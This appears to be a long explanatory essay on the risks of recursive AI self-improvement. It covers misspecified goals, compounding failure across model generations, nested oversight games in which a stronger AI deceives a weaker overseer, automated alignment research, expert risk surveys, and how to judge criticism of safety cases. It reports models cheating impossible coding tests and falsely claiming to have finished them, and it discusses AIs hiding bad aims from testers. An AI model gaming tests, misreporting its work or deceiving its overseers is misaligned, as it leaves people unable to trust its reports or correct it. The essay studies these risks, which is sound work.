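Even an AI that kept its goal perfectly through every redesign could become more dangerous if the goal were slightly wrong. Cross and colleagues show this with the railway. People and the AI both rate each outcome from 0 to 1, and the AI is wrong about one of the four:

| Switch setting | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
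| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Let *k* stand for the AI's optimising power, meaning its ability to bring about outcomes that it rates highly. In one of the models that Cross and colleagues describe, the probability of each outcome is proportional to its starting probability times e<sup>*kg*</sup>, where *g* is the outcome's value to the AI. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the results are:

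| Optimising power *k* | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

A minor flaw in an AGI's goal makes little difference while the system has little power. Self-improvement increases that power (*k*), so it can turn the flaw into a disaster without changing the goal.

Cross and colleagues proved that if people consider no outcome perfect, limiting the share of values the AI gets wrong rules out the worst case only if the limit allows no errors. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, and one badly wrong value among them could be enough to cause the worst case. If people rate some outcomes as perfect, the training can tolerate a few more errors.

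Their result shows that a catastrophic error is possible but not that it is likely, since a random mistake would seldom make the worst outcome look like the best. They also consider what happens as optimising power grows without limit, and recommend designs that restrain it. One such design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the best few per cent of its options. If it chose from the top 1% of a million equally likely settings, it would pick a single disastrous setting among them only about once in 10,000 choices. The AI would perform somewhat worse, however, which a developer in a race might not accept.

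### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

If nobody can supply a complete proof, developers can still check each new AI before using it to help build the next. Even a small chance of failure at each step then adds up. If each generation has a 99% chance of being aligned, given that the previous one was, the chance that 50 generations in a row are aligned is

0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. After 69 generations the chance is down to one half.

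| Chance of failure per generation | Chance of at least one failure in 50 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 2 in 100 million | 1 in a million |

To keep the total risk over 50 generations at one in a million, developers would need a failure rate of about 1 in 50 million per generation. By the rule of three, a track record could support that rate only after 150 million generations without a failure.

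These figures assume that failures are independent and equally likely at every step. The chance of any failure could be as low as 1% if a single shared flaw caused all of them, or as high as 50% if no two ever happened together. If the failure rate instead started at 1% and halved with each generation, the total risk would stay below 2% however long the chain. Whether alignment methods can improve faster than the systems they have to check is one of the main points in dispute.

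An alignment failure might be temporary, because people could notice it and return to an earlier version. But a misaligned AI that helps check its successor may approve another misaligned one, so the failure could easily carry over to later versions.

### Can a weaker AI oversee a stronger one?

Checking each generation with the previous one means that a weaker system has to judge a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and two colleagues treated this as a game between an overseer and a stronger AI that tries to deceive it. They borrowed Elo ratings from chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the overseer leads by *d* points, its chance of winning is

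1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

An overseer that trails by 400 points wins about 9% of the time.

General ability does not translate directly into skill at oversight. Engels and colleagues assumed that each side's rating in a game stays flat while a model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. The four games they tested were a debate, the party game Mafia, a wargame, and a game in which the overseer had to find a backdoor (a deliberately planted weakness) in computer code.

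They then studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps make each check easier but require more checks. For example, suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage against an AI of equal ability, perhaps because a flaw is easier to find than to hide, and loses one point of that advantage for each point by which the AI is stronger. Suppose also that the final AI is 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

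| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 88% | 37% |

Two steps are best here. With more steps, easier checks no longer make up for the additional chances to fail.

In the four games, Engels and colleagues estimated that nested oversight across a 400-point gap would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with backdoors and 9.4% in the wargame. The rates fell further for stronger AIs. The researchers used the term "Compton constant" for the probability that humans lose control of a very powerful AI. The term is named after Arthur Compton, who said he had set a limit of three in a million for the atomic bomb. Tegmark put this probability of losing control at about 90%.

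This is close to the failure rate in three of the games, but it assumes that the strong AI is hostile, since an aligned one would have no reason to deceive its overseer. It also assumes that developers race ahead while relying mainly on this sort of oversight, and that losing one contest means losing control for good. The games must also resemble real oversight, and their trends must continue well beyond the models tested. Debate alone would have given a failure rate of 48%, so the estimate depends heavily on which game is considered most realistic. Unlike Compton's limit, the new constant is an estimate of the risk itself, and it is very uncertain.

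### Letting AI do the alignment research

Many researchers at AI companies hope that AI will help find better alignment methods as it becomes more capable. Agent 0, which people have checked, would help show that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 would do the same for Agent 2, and so on. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this plan could fail even if none of the agents helping with the research is scheming.

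The argument begins with tasks that have no clear test of success and that people tend to judge badly. Deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a future, more capable model is such a task, while checking a mathematical proof is not. Developers cannot give a possibly misaligned AI the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it proves.

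Scientists in other fields have made plenty of bad judgements too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that correcting such errors takes repeated trials, and that in alignment, researchers might discover an error only after a misaligned AI is in use.

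AI-written research will probably contain errors that are harder to find than human ones. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can also produce more papers than people have time to read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that nobody can follow.

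Current models already make similar errors, though people can still often catch them. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports, which found that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

Correct papers can still lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose the papers reduce the chance of scheming from 50% to 0.1% if the theory is right, but provide no evidence if it is wrong. With a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, the overall chance of scheming is about 5%, roughly fifty times what the papers seem to show.

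One remedy is to train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over to harder tasks. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty well, the agent will not learn much about it from them. Another remedy is to divide a hard judgement into easier parts, as in a debate between two AIs where a person only has to decide the crucial point. Some parts may still be difficult to judge, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no good method for recombining parts whose uncertainties are related.

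Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how often such errors would occur, and human researchers would make some of them too. Their argument is strongest against letting AI agents make the final safety judgement. People can check agents' work much more easily when the agents are writing code or searching for flaws. To measure the problem, they suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them.

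### Keeping people in the process

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) calls full automation of alignment research close to a contradiction. If people build an AI to do all later alignment work, building that AI is the last alignment work people do, and they have to get it right. He accepts that some automated checking would be better than none if self-improvement goes ahead anyway, but describes relying on it as a "Hail Mary" approach.

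Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, recommend that people and AI do the research together at every stage. They expect this "co-improvement" to be faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement, because people can steer the work and learn from it. They also hope that an AI with superhuman skill in the theory of machine learning could help create provably safe systems. However, they expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. People would have had more chances to influence that system, but they would still need a reason to trust it.

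Conitzer doubts that people could stay meaningfully involved if self-improvement became very fast or complex. A judge deciding whether to grant bail may hesitate to overrule a simple but hard-to-interpret AI system that labels the defendant "high-risk". If so, people will find it even harder to reject a superhuman AI's argument that its successor is safe.

In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to preventing an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks people gave such different answers because they imagined different outcomes. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that runs factories and robots, and others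 one whose thinking people could no longer follow at all. The LHC's safety group, by contrast, had a definite list of hazards to examine. Without some agreement on what might go wrong, nobody can write the specification that a proof or a safety check would need.

A developer might start self-improvement without any guarantee if it expected a rival to do so. Conitzer analyses this choice as a game between two players. A player who starts self-improvement gains 1 but causes expected damage *r* to each player. Suppose two processes do twice the damage of one. If *r* is 0.75, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, both end up worse off than if neither had. If *r* is 1.5, each player does better by not starting.

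The result changes if two processes are no more dangerous than one, for example because self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. With *r* at 1.5, a player who expects the other to wait should also wait. But a player who expects the other to start loses 1.5 by waiting and only 0.5 by joining in, so both may start even though neither would start alone. Conitzer compares them to two neighbours who light large candles in a shared house that may be highly flammable, each because the other is going to do it anyway. He suspects that AI companies could drift into this position because each is used to the others pressing ahead, and thinks they should be able to agree to wait.

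## Why do researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will be benign?

Whether it is reckless to light a candle in Conitzer's shared house depends on how flammable the house is. AI researchers disagree widely on the equivalent question of how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. Some put the chance below 1% and others above 50%, although they have seen the same models and read many of the same papers.

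### What researchers say when asked

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026. Its main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The average is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

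AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023, and about 10% replied. Across three versions of the question, 51% of those who answered, or about 760 people, gave a chance of at least 10%. Nobody knows what most of the other invited researchers think. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The answers date from December 2024, long before the Hugging Face breach.

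The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of a less extreme event, an AI-caused disaster causing a set human toll or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute also surveyed superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting other events. The table compares these forecasts with the AI Impacts results and a survey of people at a meeting of AI safety leaders.

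| Who answered | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
| 59 attendees of an AI safety summit, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts | Major AI-caused disaster by 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters | Major AI-caused disaster by 2050 | 70% |
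| General public | Major AI-caused disaster by 2050 | 35% |

The forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Someone can think a disaster of this kind is likely and still consider extinction very unlikely.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a smaller survey that asked specifically about self-improvement. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not at all plausible. Yet nearly half of the 103 expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run.

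Many researchers are both hopeful and worried about advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The wording of a question can change the answers a great deal. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked when every *occupation* could be automated, they answered 2098. The answers about extinction seem steadier. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey used four versions of that question, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

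### Why a survey cannot set a risk bound

A survey can measure average opinion precisely even if nobody knows the risk. The answers in 2023 had a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of 23 percentage points. If 1,489 people give answers with that spread, the 95% margin of error on their average is about

1.96 × 23/√1,489 ≈ 1.2 percentage points

Asking four times as many people would halve this margin. But if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption, their average would be just as precise and still wrong.

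A risk bound has to rule out higher values. The median answer doesn't, because up to half the respondents gave a higher one, and the highest answer was 100%, which rules out nothing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Tegmark's figure of 90% for the Compton constant and Anthropic's rating of "low" are also estimates, not bounds.

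Even close agreement may add little evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in 2023. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, which would mean they come largely from one source.

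### The hopeful case

Optimistic researchers start from how present models behave. These models follow most instructions and have learned from human writing much about what people want. Developers can also correct them, as the improved audit score of Claude Opus 5.5 and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggest. If AI improves in small steps, each new model will resemble one people already know, and most mistakes will appear while still small enough to fix.

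Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, made an argument of this kind on the Lex Fridman podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs it from the transcript. LeCun expects very capable AI to emerge gradually. He thinks that people's own AI assistants would act like spam filters against an AI trying to manipulate them, and would be at least as clever as it. He also argues that breakthroughs would spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Other hopeful guests on the podcast argued that AI lacks the drives that might make it dangerous, because people design it and it does not evolve.

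The argument from gradual correction is the strongest of these because there is a record to support it. The argument about assistants works only if the assistants do not share the attacker's faults, which is doubtful if developers trained both in much the same way. Anyone who makes the argument about drives has to answer Omohundro, who derived self-protection merely from having a goal, without appealing to evolution.

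### The worried case

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) argues that there is reason to worry because people can build a machine vastly better than any human at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world, and may do so fairly soon. Unless they make sure that its goals match human values, Häggström argues, the machine may develop very different goals and put those first. Häggström considers when such a machine could be built much more open to debate than whether it could be.

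Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a stronger version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they argue that AI will advance beyond the human level, and that the goals developers specify in training will not be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself. They add that developers grow neural networks instead of designing them, so engineers cannot inspect what a network is planning.

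These concerns can hold even if present models behave well, because a model that hides bad aims can look as good as a trustworthy one. Häggström calls safety testing largely circular, since the results are informative only if the model is not deceiving its testers. Gradual correction has a related weakness, because developers can apply what they learn from a failure only if they can still change the system afterwards.

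Hopeful researchers can reply that a model would probably have bad aims before it was good at hiding them, so people would notice some clumsy attempts first. How often hidden aims would show is a crucial question, and reasonable people who answer it differently can reach very different conclusions about whether advanced AI will be benign.

Suppose two researchers both start with a 10% probability that a model has hidden bad aims, and both see it behave well in 100 independent tests. The hopeful one thinks that such aims would show in 5% of tests. A model that had them would then pass all 100 with a probability of 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, so the probability that this one has them drops to

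(0.1 × 0.006)/(0.1 × 0.006 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.07%

The worried researcher thinks hidden aims would show in only 0.1% of tests, so a model that had them would pass all 100 tests about 90% of the time. The same calculation then gives a 9.1% probability that the model has hidden aims. The two researchers agree on every test result, but their probabilities differ by a factor of more than 100.

### Where the arguments part

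Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern in hundreds of real arguments. They collected what guests said about the risks of AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and a third model combined their work. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. Two people checked 200 of these reconstructions, and neither had any reservations about 196 of them.

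On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs, and judged that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. For each contradictory pair, they looked for the premises on which the speakers disagreed, then picked out the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

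| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining disagreements were about definitions. The speakers talked mostly about current facts but disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts. In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, a third of the disagreements were about values, such as whether a friendship with a machine can be worth as much as one with a person.

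Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun with Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent AI permanently. Yampolskiy likens such control to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more while modifying itself and dealing with hostile people. Both men consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AIs could make a failure recoverable. They also disagree about whether the history of countermeasures is relevant to a disaster that leaves no second chance.

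These results describe the guests of one podcast, who are not a random sample of researchers, and the reasons people give in public may differ from the ones that persuaded them. The thousands of pairs also come from only 193 conclusions, although Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics. But an earlier project, in which opposing experts spent months working through their differences and hardly moved closer together, also traced those differences mainly to causes and forecasts.

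Koçak and colleagues suggest that new evidence can narrow such disagreements. It should help with disagreements about the speed of progress, and researchers can plant bad aims in models and count how often they show up in the models' behavior. Evidence is less likely to narrow disagreement about whether people could recover if a very capable AI escaped their control, because the most direct evidence would be the disaster itself.

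The study may also understate disagreement about values. It compared arguments about whether AI is dangerous, but people who agree about the danger can still disagree about how much risk to accept. LeCun could agree with Yampolskiy that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and still consider the risk manageable.

### Safe, or safer than the rival?

Yudkowsky's rule was not to proceed until he knew it was safe. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he describes realising that he was "not being graded on a curve", since even the best available project might kill everyone. Vladimir Nesov, the commenter who told Legg that finishing sooner is pointless without a good outcome, took the same view.

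Legg objected that the careful team would probably not finish first. This suggests that if the safest design will arrive too late to matter, a developer should ask which of the designs likely to come first is the safest.

Some invented numbers show why this is tempting. Suppose a careful team's design has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe but only a 10% chance of being finished first. Otherwise a reckless rival wins, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is

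0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.1%

If the team does less safety work, its design has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe but a 60% chance of coming first:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%

So the more dangerous design lowers the total risk. But 18% would still be an appalling risk, and the calculation works only if the team knows how dangerous its own design is. If the true figure is 40% instead of 10%, the total rises to 36%, and a team that has skipped much of the safety work is poorly equipped to tell which figure is right. The rival may also make this calculation and speed up.

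Another commenter pointed out that the careful team might not have to be the first to build an AGI. If it solved the safety problem while someone else was finishing an AGI, the two teams could perhaps combine their results. This weakens Legg's objection about the race, but not his doubt that anyone can solve safety without a concrete design.

The collider physicists only had to show that their own machine was safe, because nobody claimed that a more dangerous collider would start up if CERN waited.

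### Risking other people's lives

Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead is starting to open, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes if it succeeded, but it has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström notes that AI companies offer much larger benefits, but they put billions of lives at risk and have hardly asked anyone's permission.

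He does not demand zero risk, since even crossing a street could conceivably start a chain of events that ends in a global disaster. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He put his own at 2%, because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might help avert them. This standard is also comparative, and the alternative is a world without advanced AI.

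With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström is wary of such calculations when the probability is tiny, so he does not treat the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk as decisive. That caution applies much less to a 2% risk.

He also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be

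0.98<sup>35</sup> ≈ 49%

Häggström does not state how much risk he would accept, but he judges the present risk to be well into double digits, far above his limit. Readers can reject that estimate and still agree with him that developers must convincingly show the risk is small before they release a model.

Consent is harder to define for AI than for surgery. If each person could veto any project that affected them, hardly any large project would go ahead, but people who cannot opt out have not consented in the medical sense. Häggström instead proposes democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. An election in one country would still leave out most of the people at risk, which may be why he also wants binding international agreements.

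Researchers disagree about how to respond to the risk. When AI Impacts asked them which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one.

### Salaries and self-selection

The heads of the AI companies know about the danger. Häggström cites a 2023 interview in which Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25%. Häggström suggests several reasons they carry on anyway. They may believe that someone else would build the technology if they did not, that it is safer in their hands, or that they will solve alignment in time. The market also rewards speed. He admits that guessing at other people's motives is fraught.

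Being paid by an AI company could bias what people say about the danger in either direction. Employees might play it down to protect their company. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says that executives sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Employees might also exaggerate the danger, because saying that a machine could end the world makes it sound powerful and so helps promote it. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of an interview series to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

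The non-profit Palisade Research made that series with current and former staff of the leading laboratories. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that in September a safety researcher still employed at Anthropic put the chance over the next ten years above 10%. Such statements seem unlikely to protect an employer.

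However, they do not show what most employees think. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented. People who already worry about AI are more likely to join a safety team, just as they are more likely to attend a summit on the subject. In another study, more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one.

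Selection also affects how confident laboratory staff are in their own work. Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified for safety jobs at AI companies, and half of them think such work makes AI safer. If 80% of that half and 10% of the other half take these jobs, the companies employ 400 believers and 50 doubters. Almost nine in ten of their safety staff then believe the work makes AI safer, although the qualified people are evenly divided.

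## How can technically useful criticism be told from other criticism?

A safety team whose members nearly all believe in its work needs criticism from outside. The team will get more criticism than it can act on, and much of it will not improve the safety argument. Sorting critics by their credentials or manners is quick but unreliable, because an angry amateur can spot a gap that a professor missed.

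Technical usefulness is better judged one objection at a time. A criticism is technically useful if the critic names the disputed step and the calculation or observation that would settle the matter, and if the criticism, were it right, would change a number, a design or a decision. Kent's corrections to the RHIC papers clearly meet these conditions. He disputed particular bounds, anyone could redo the arithmetic, and Busza and colleagues revised their paper. The objection "Nobody knows what will happen" fails because it isn't aimed at any particular step and applies equally well to any new device.

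A criticism can pass the test and still be wrong. Even then, it can be useful, because answering it means checking a step that people had taken for granted.

### How engineers record a doubt

Safety engineers use "defeater", an idea taken from the philosopher John Pollock, to mean a specific reason to doubt a premise, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. Suppose someone concludes that a wall is red because it looks red. A receipt for white wall paint is evidence against that conclusion. If they learn instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, the wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

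John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a method for testing safety cases. Engineers write each doubt next to the step of the argument it concerns, then look for evidence that removes it. Their confidence grows as they remove more doubts, but the method does not cover doubts that nobody thought of.

As an invented example, suppose a company claims that its AI office assistant leaks private data in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. It has run 300,000 test tasks without detecting a leak, so the rule of three gives exactly this bound. Critics then raise four objections:

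| Objection | Step it attacks | What would settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automatic grader misses some leaks | The evidence of no leaks | Plant 500 leaks and count how many it finds | It finds 400 |
| The tests include no documents over 50 pages | The inference from tests to real use | Check the records of real use | 2% of real tasks involve one |
| The company changed the model after the tests | The premise that customers get the tested model | Compare the two versions | They are identical |
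| AI is unpredictable | None | The critic does not say | No entry |

The first objection changes the company's bound. If the grader finds only 80% of leaks, the 300,000 tests count as 240,000, and the bound rises to 1 in 80,000. The company would need another 75,000 clean tests to restore its claim.

The second criticism could change the design. If the assistant leaked data from every long document, the true leak rate would be 1 in 50, or 2,000 times the claimed limit. The company can test the assistant as thoroughly on long documents as on short ones, or have it pass long documents to a person and claim the limit only for short ones.

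The third objection was wrong, but it stays in the record with its answer so that the next reviewer knows someone checked it and can reopen the question after an update. For a self-improving AI, reviewers would have to reopen the question after every change. The fourth objection could become a defeater if the critic named a kind of task on which the assistant's behaviour varied between runs.

### The collider lawsuits

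Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, helped start the public dispute about RHIC. In 1999 *Scientific American* printed his letter asking whether the machine could make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that it could not, but mentioned strangelets as another speculative danger, which he also thought implausible. Newspapers took up the story, and Brookhaven commissioned its review. Wilczek served on the panel.

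Wagner sued to stop RHIC and failed. In March 2008 he and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to delay the LHC until the American agencies that had helped pay for it produced an environmental assessment. The judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the LHC was safe. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the machine, so the environmental law did not apply to its contribution. An appeals court added in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle Wagner to sue.

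Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied a standard closer to that of science when it rejected a similar complaint that year. The complainant had to describe at least a conceivable connection between the experiments and the disaster. General distrust of the laws of physics was not enough, however great the feared damage. This is close to requiring critics to name the step in the safety argument that they dispute.

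Legal filings combine many kinds of objection, so judging a lawsuit as a whole can hide a good point. Wagner and other critics argued that cosmic rays provide little evidence about slow black holes. This objection was technically useful and correct, because it identified the gap that Giddings and Mangano filled with the argument from white dwarfs. The demand for an American environmental assessment concerned a legal duty and did not challenge any step in the physics.

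### Plaga's black hole

Rainer Plaga, a German astrophysicist, made a more precise objection in August 2008, a month before the LHC started. Giddings and Mangano had argued that a dangerous black hole would have consumed white dwarfs long ago. Plaga described a black hole that would do its damage through heat instead. It would emit Hawking radiation while absorbing matter, and the radiation would push back matter falling in. The black hole would therefore grow slowly and turn much of what it absorbed into radiation, which could harm the Earth or at least the area around CERN. Plaga argued that astronomers would not notice such black holes inside stars, so the survival of white dwarfs did not rule them out.

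His objection passes all three parts of the test. He attacked the inference from white dwarfs to the Earth, and he used a published model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms that other physicists could check. He also proposed precautions for operating the collider.

Giddings and Mangano replied within three weeks that the scenario was internally inconsistent. Plaga revised his paper but kept his conclusion. In 2009 Casadio and Harms, with Sergio Fabi, calculated how black holes would grow in their own model and found that the black holes did not seem able to reach a catastrophic size. Plaga was probably wrong, but the safety case was stronger afterwards because physicists had examined one more way it could fail. They could do so quickly because both sides accepted the same theory of gravity and largely agreed on what counted as a mistake.

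### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The best-known early criticisms of AI safety research concerned the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Goertzel's *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010) attacked a view he attributed to the institute's circle. In the copy published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he defines it as the idea that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI is "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race".

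Ben Goertzel, an AGI designer, wrote that he had found no clear logical argument for this idea anywhere, and promised to revise his essay if someone sent him one. He then put together the best argument he could. In this argument, an advanced AGI that is not provably friendly will probably undergo a "hard takeoff", a sudden rise to far more than human intelligence. Its values will then probably be unlike those of humans, because the great majority of possible minds have such values. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises but rejected the premises. For example, he replied that nobody would build an AGI by picking a mind at random.

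Splitting the argument into steps made it possible to see how much depends on each. Suppose someone gives both of these steps a 90% probability. The chance of a bad outcome is then

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

If Goertzel persuades that person to lower the second step to 30%, the result falls to 27%. That is no longer "highly likely", but it would still be an extraordinary risk, and Goertzel agreed that AGI carried significant risks. One reader wondered how he could accept that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything people value and still not be alarmed by his own project. This reply was useful because the reader was asking for the number missing from Goertzel's essay, the risk he assigned to his own design.

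Goertzel's criticism is weaker at explaining how the dispute could be settled. He hoped to learn from early, childlike AGIs, but nobody had one in 2010, and his opponents doubted that studying one would show how a much more capable system would behave. His criticism of the word "provably" is sharper. A proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, so he asked who would decide whether those were reasonable. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI still have to answer that question about their world models.

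### Karnofsky and tool AI

Two years later, Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity recommender GiveWell, wrote a longer critique of the institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Part of it concerned the organisation itself, including its competence and how few impressive endorsements it had. These points don't show an error in any argument about AI, but they were clearly relevant to Karnofsky's decision about whether to recommend the institute to donors.

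His best-known technical objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A navigation program finds and displays the best route but doesn't drive the car. If a very capable AI worked the same way, people could read its advice and decide what to do, so it would not need perfect values. He was disputing the inference that a very capable AI will act on its own goals. If he was right, developers should build tools.

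Yudkowsky replied that a route is safe to display because people can judge whether it is good. A plan from a far more intelligent system might have consequences its users cannot foresee, and following it could be as dangerous as letting the system act. Neither man could test this in 2012. Developers have since settled a small part of the question by not stopping at tools, even though tools may be safer. They first released chatbots that mostly gave advice, then turned them into agents because people wanted the work done for them.

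Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, read a draft and told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He promised to work on both problems. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. According to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, staff later posted two replies, and the critique became the most upvoted article on the forum LessWrong.

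Karnofsky (2016) recalls that many of the institute's supporters accepted much of what he said. They argued that so much was at stake that even a tiny chance of success justified their donations. For some time he therefore thought the main disagreement was over how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, a question that no discovery about AI could resolve.

### What METR disputed and what Anthropic changed

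METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports list objections much as engineers list defeaters. Each entry quotes or describes the disputed statement, explains the problem and rates its severity. A "significant" issue casts meaningful doubt on a claim, while a "critical" one would probably change the report's main conclusion.

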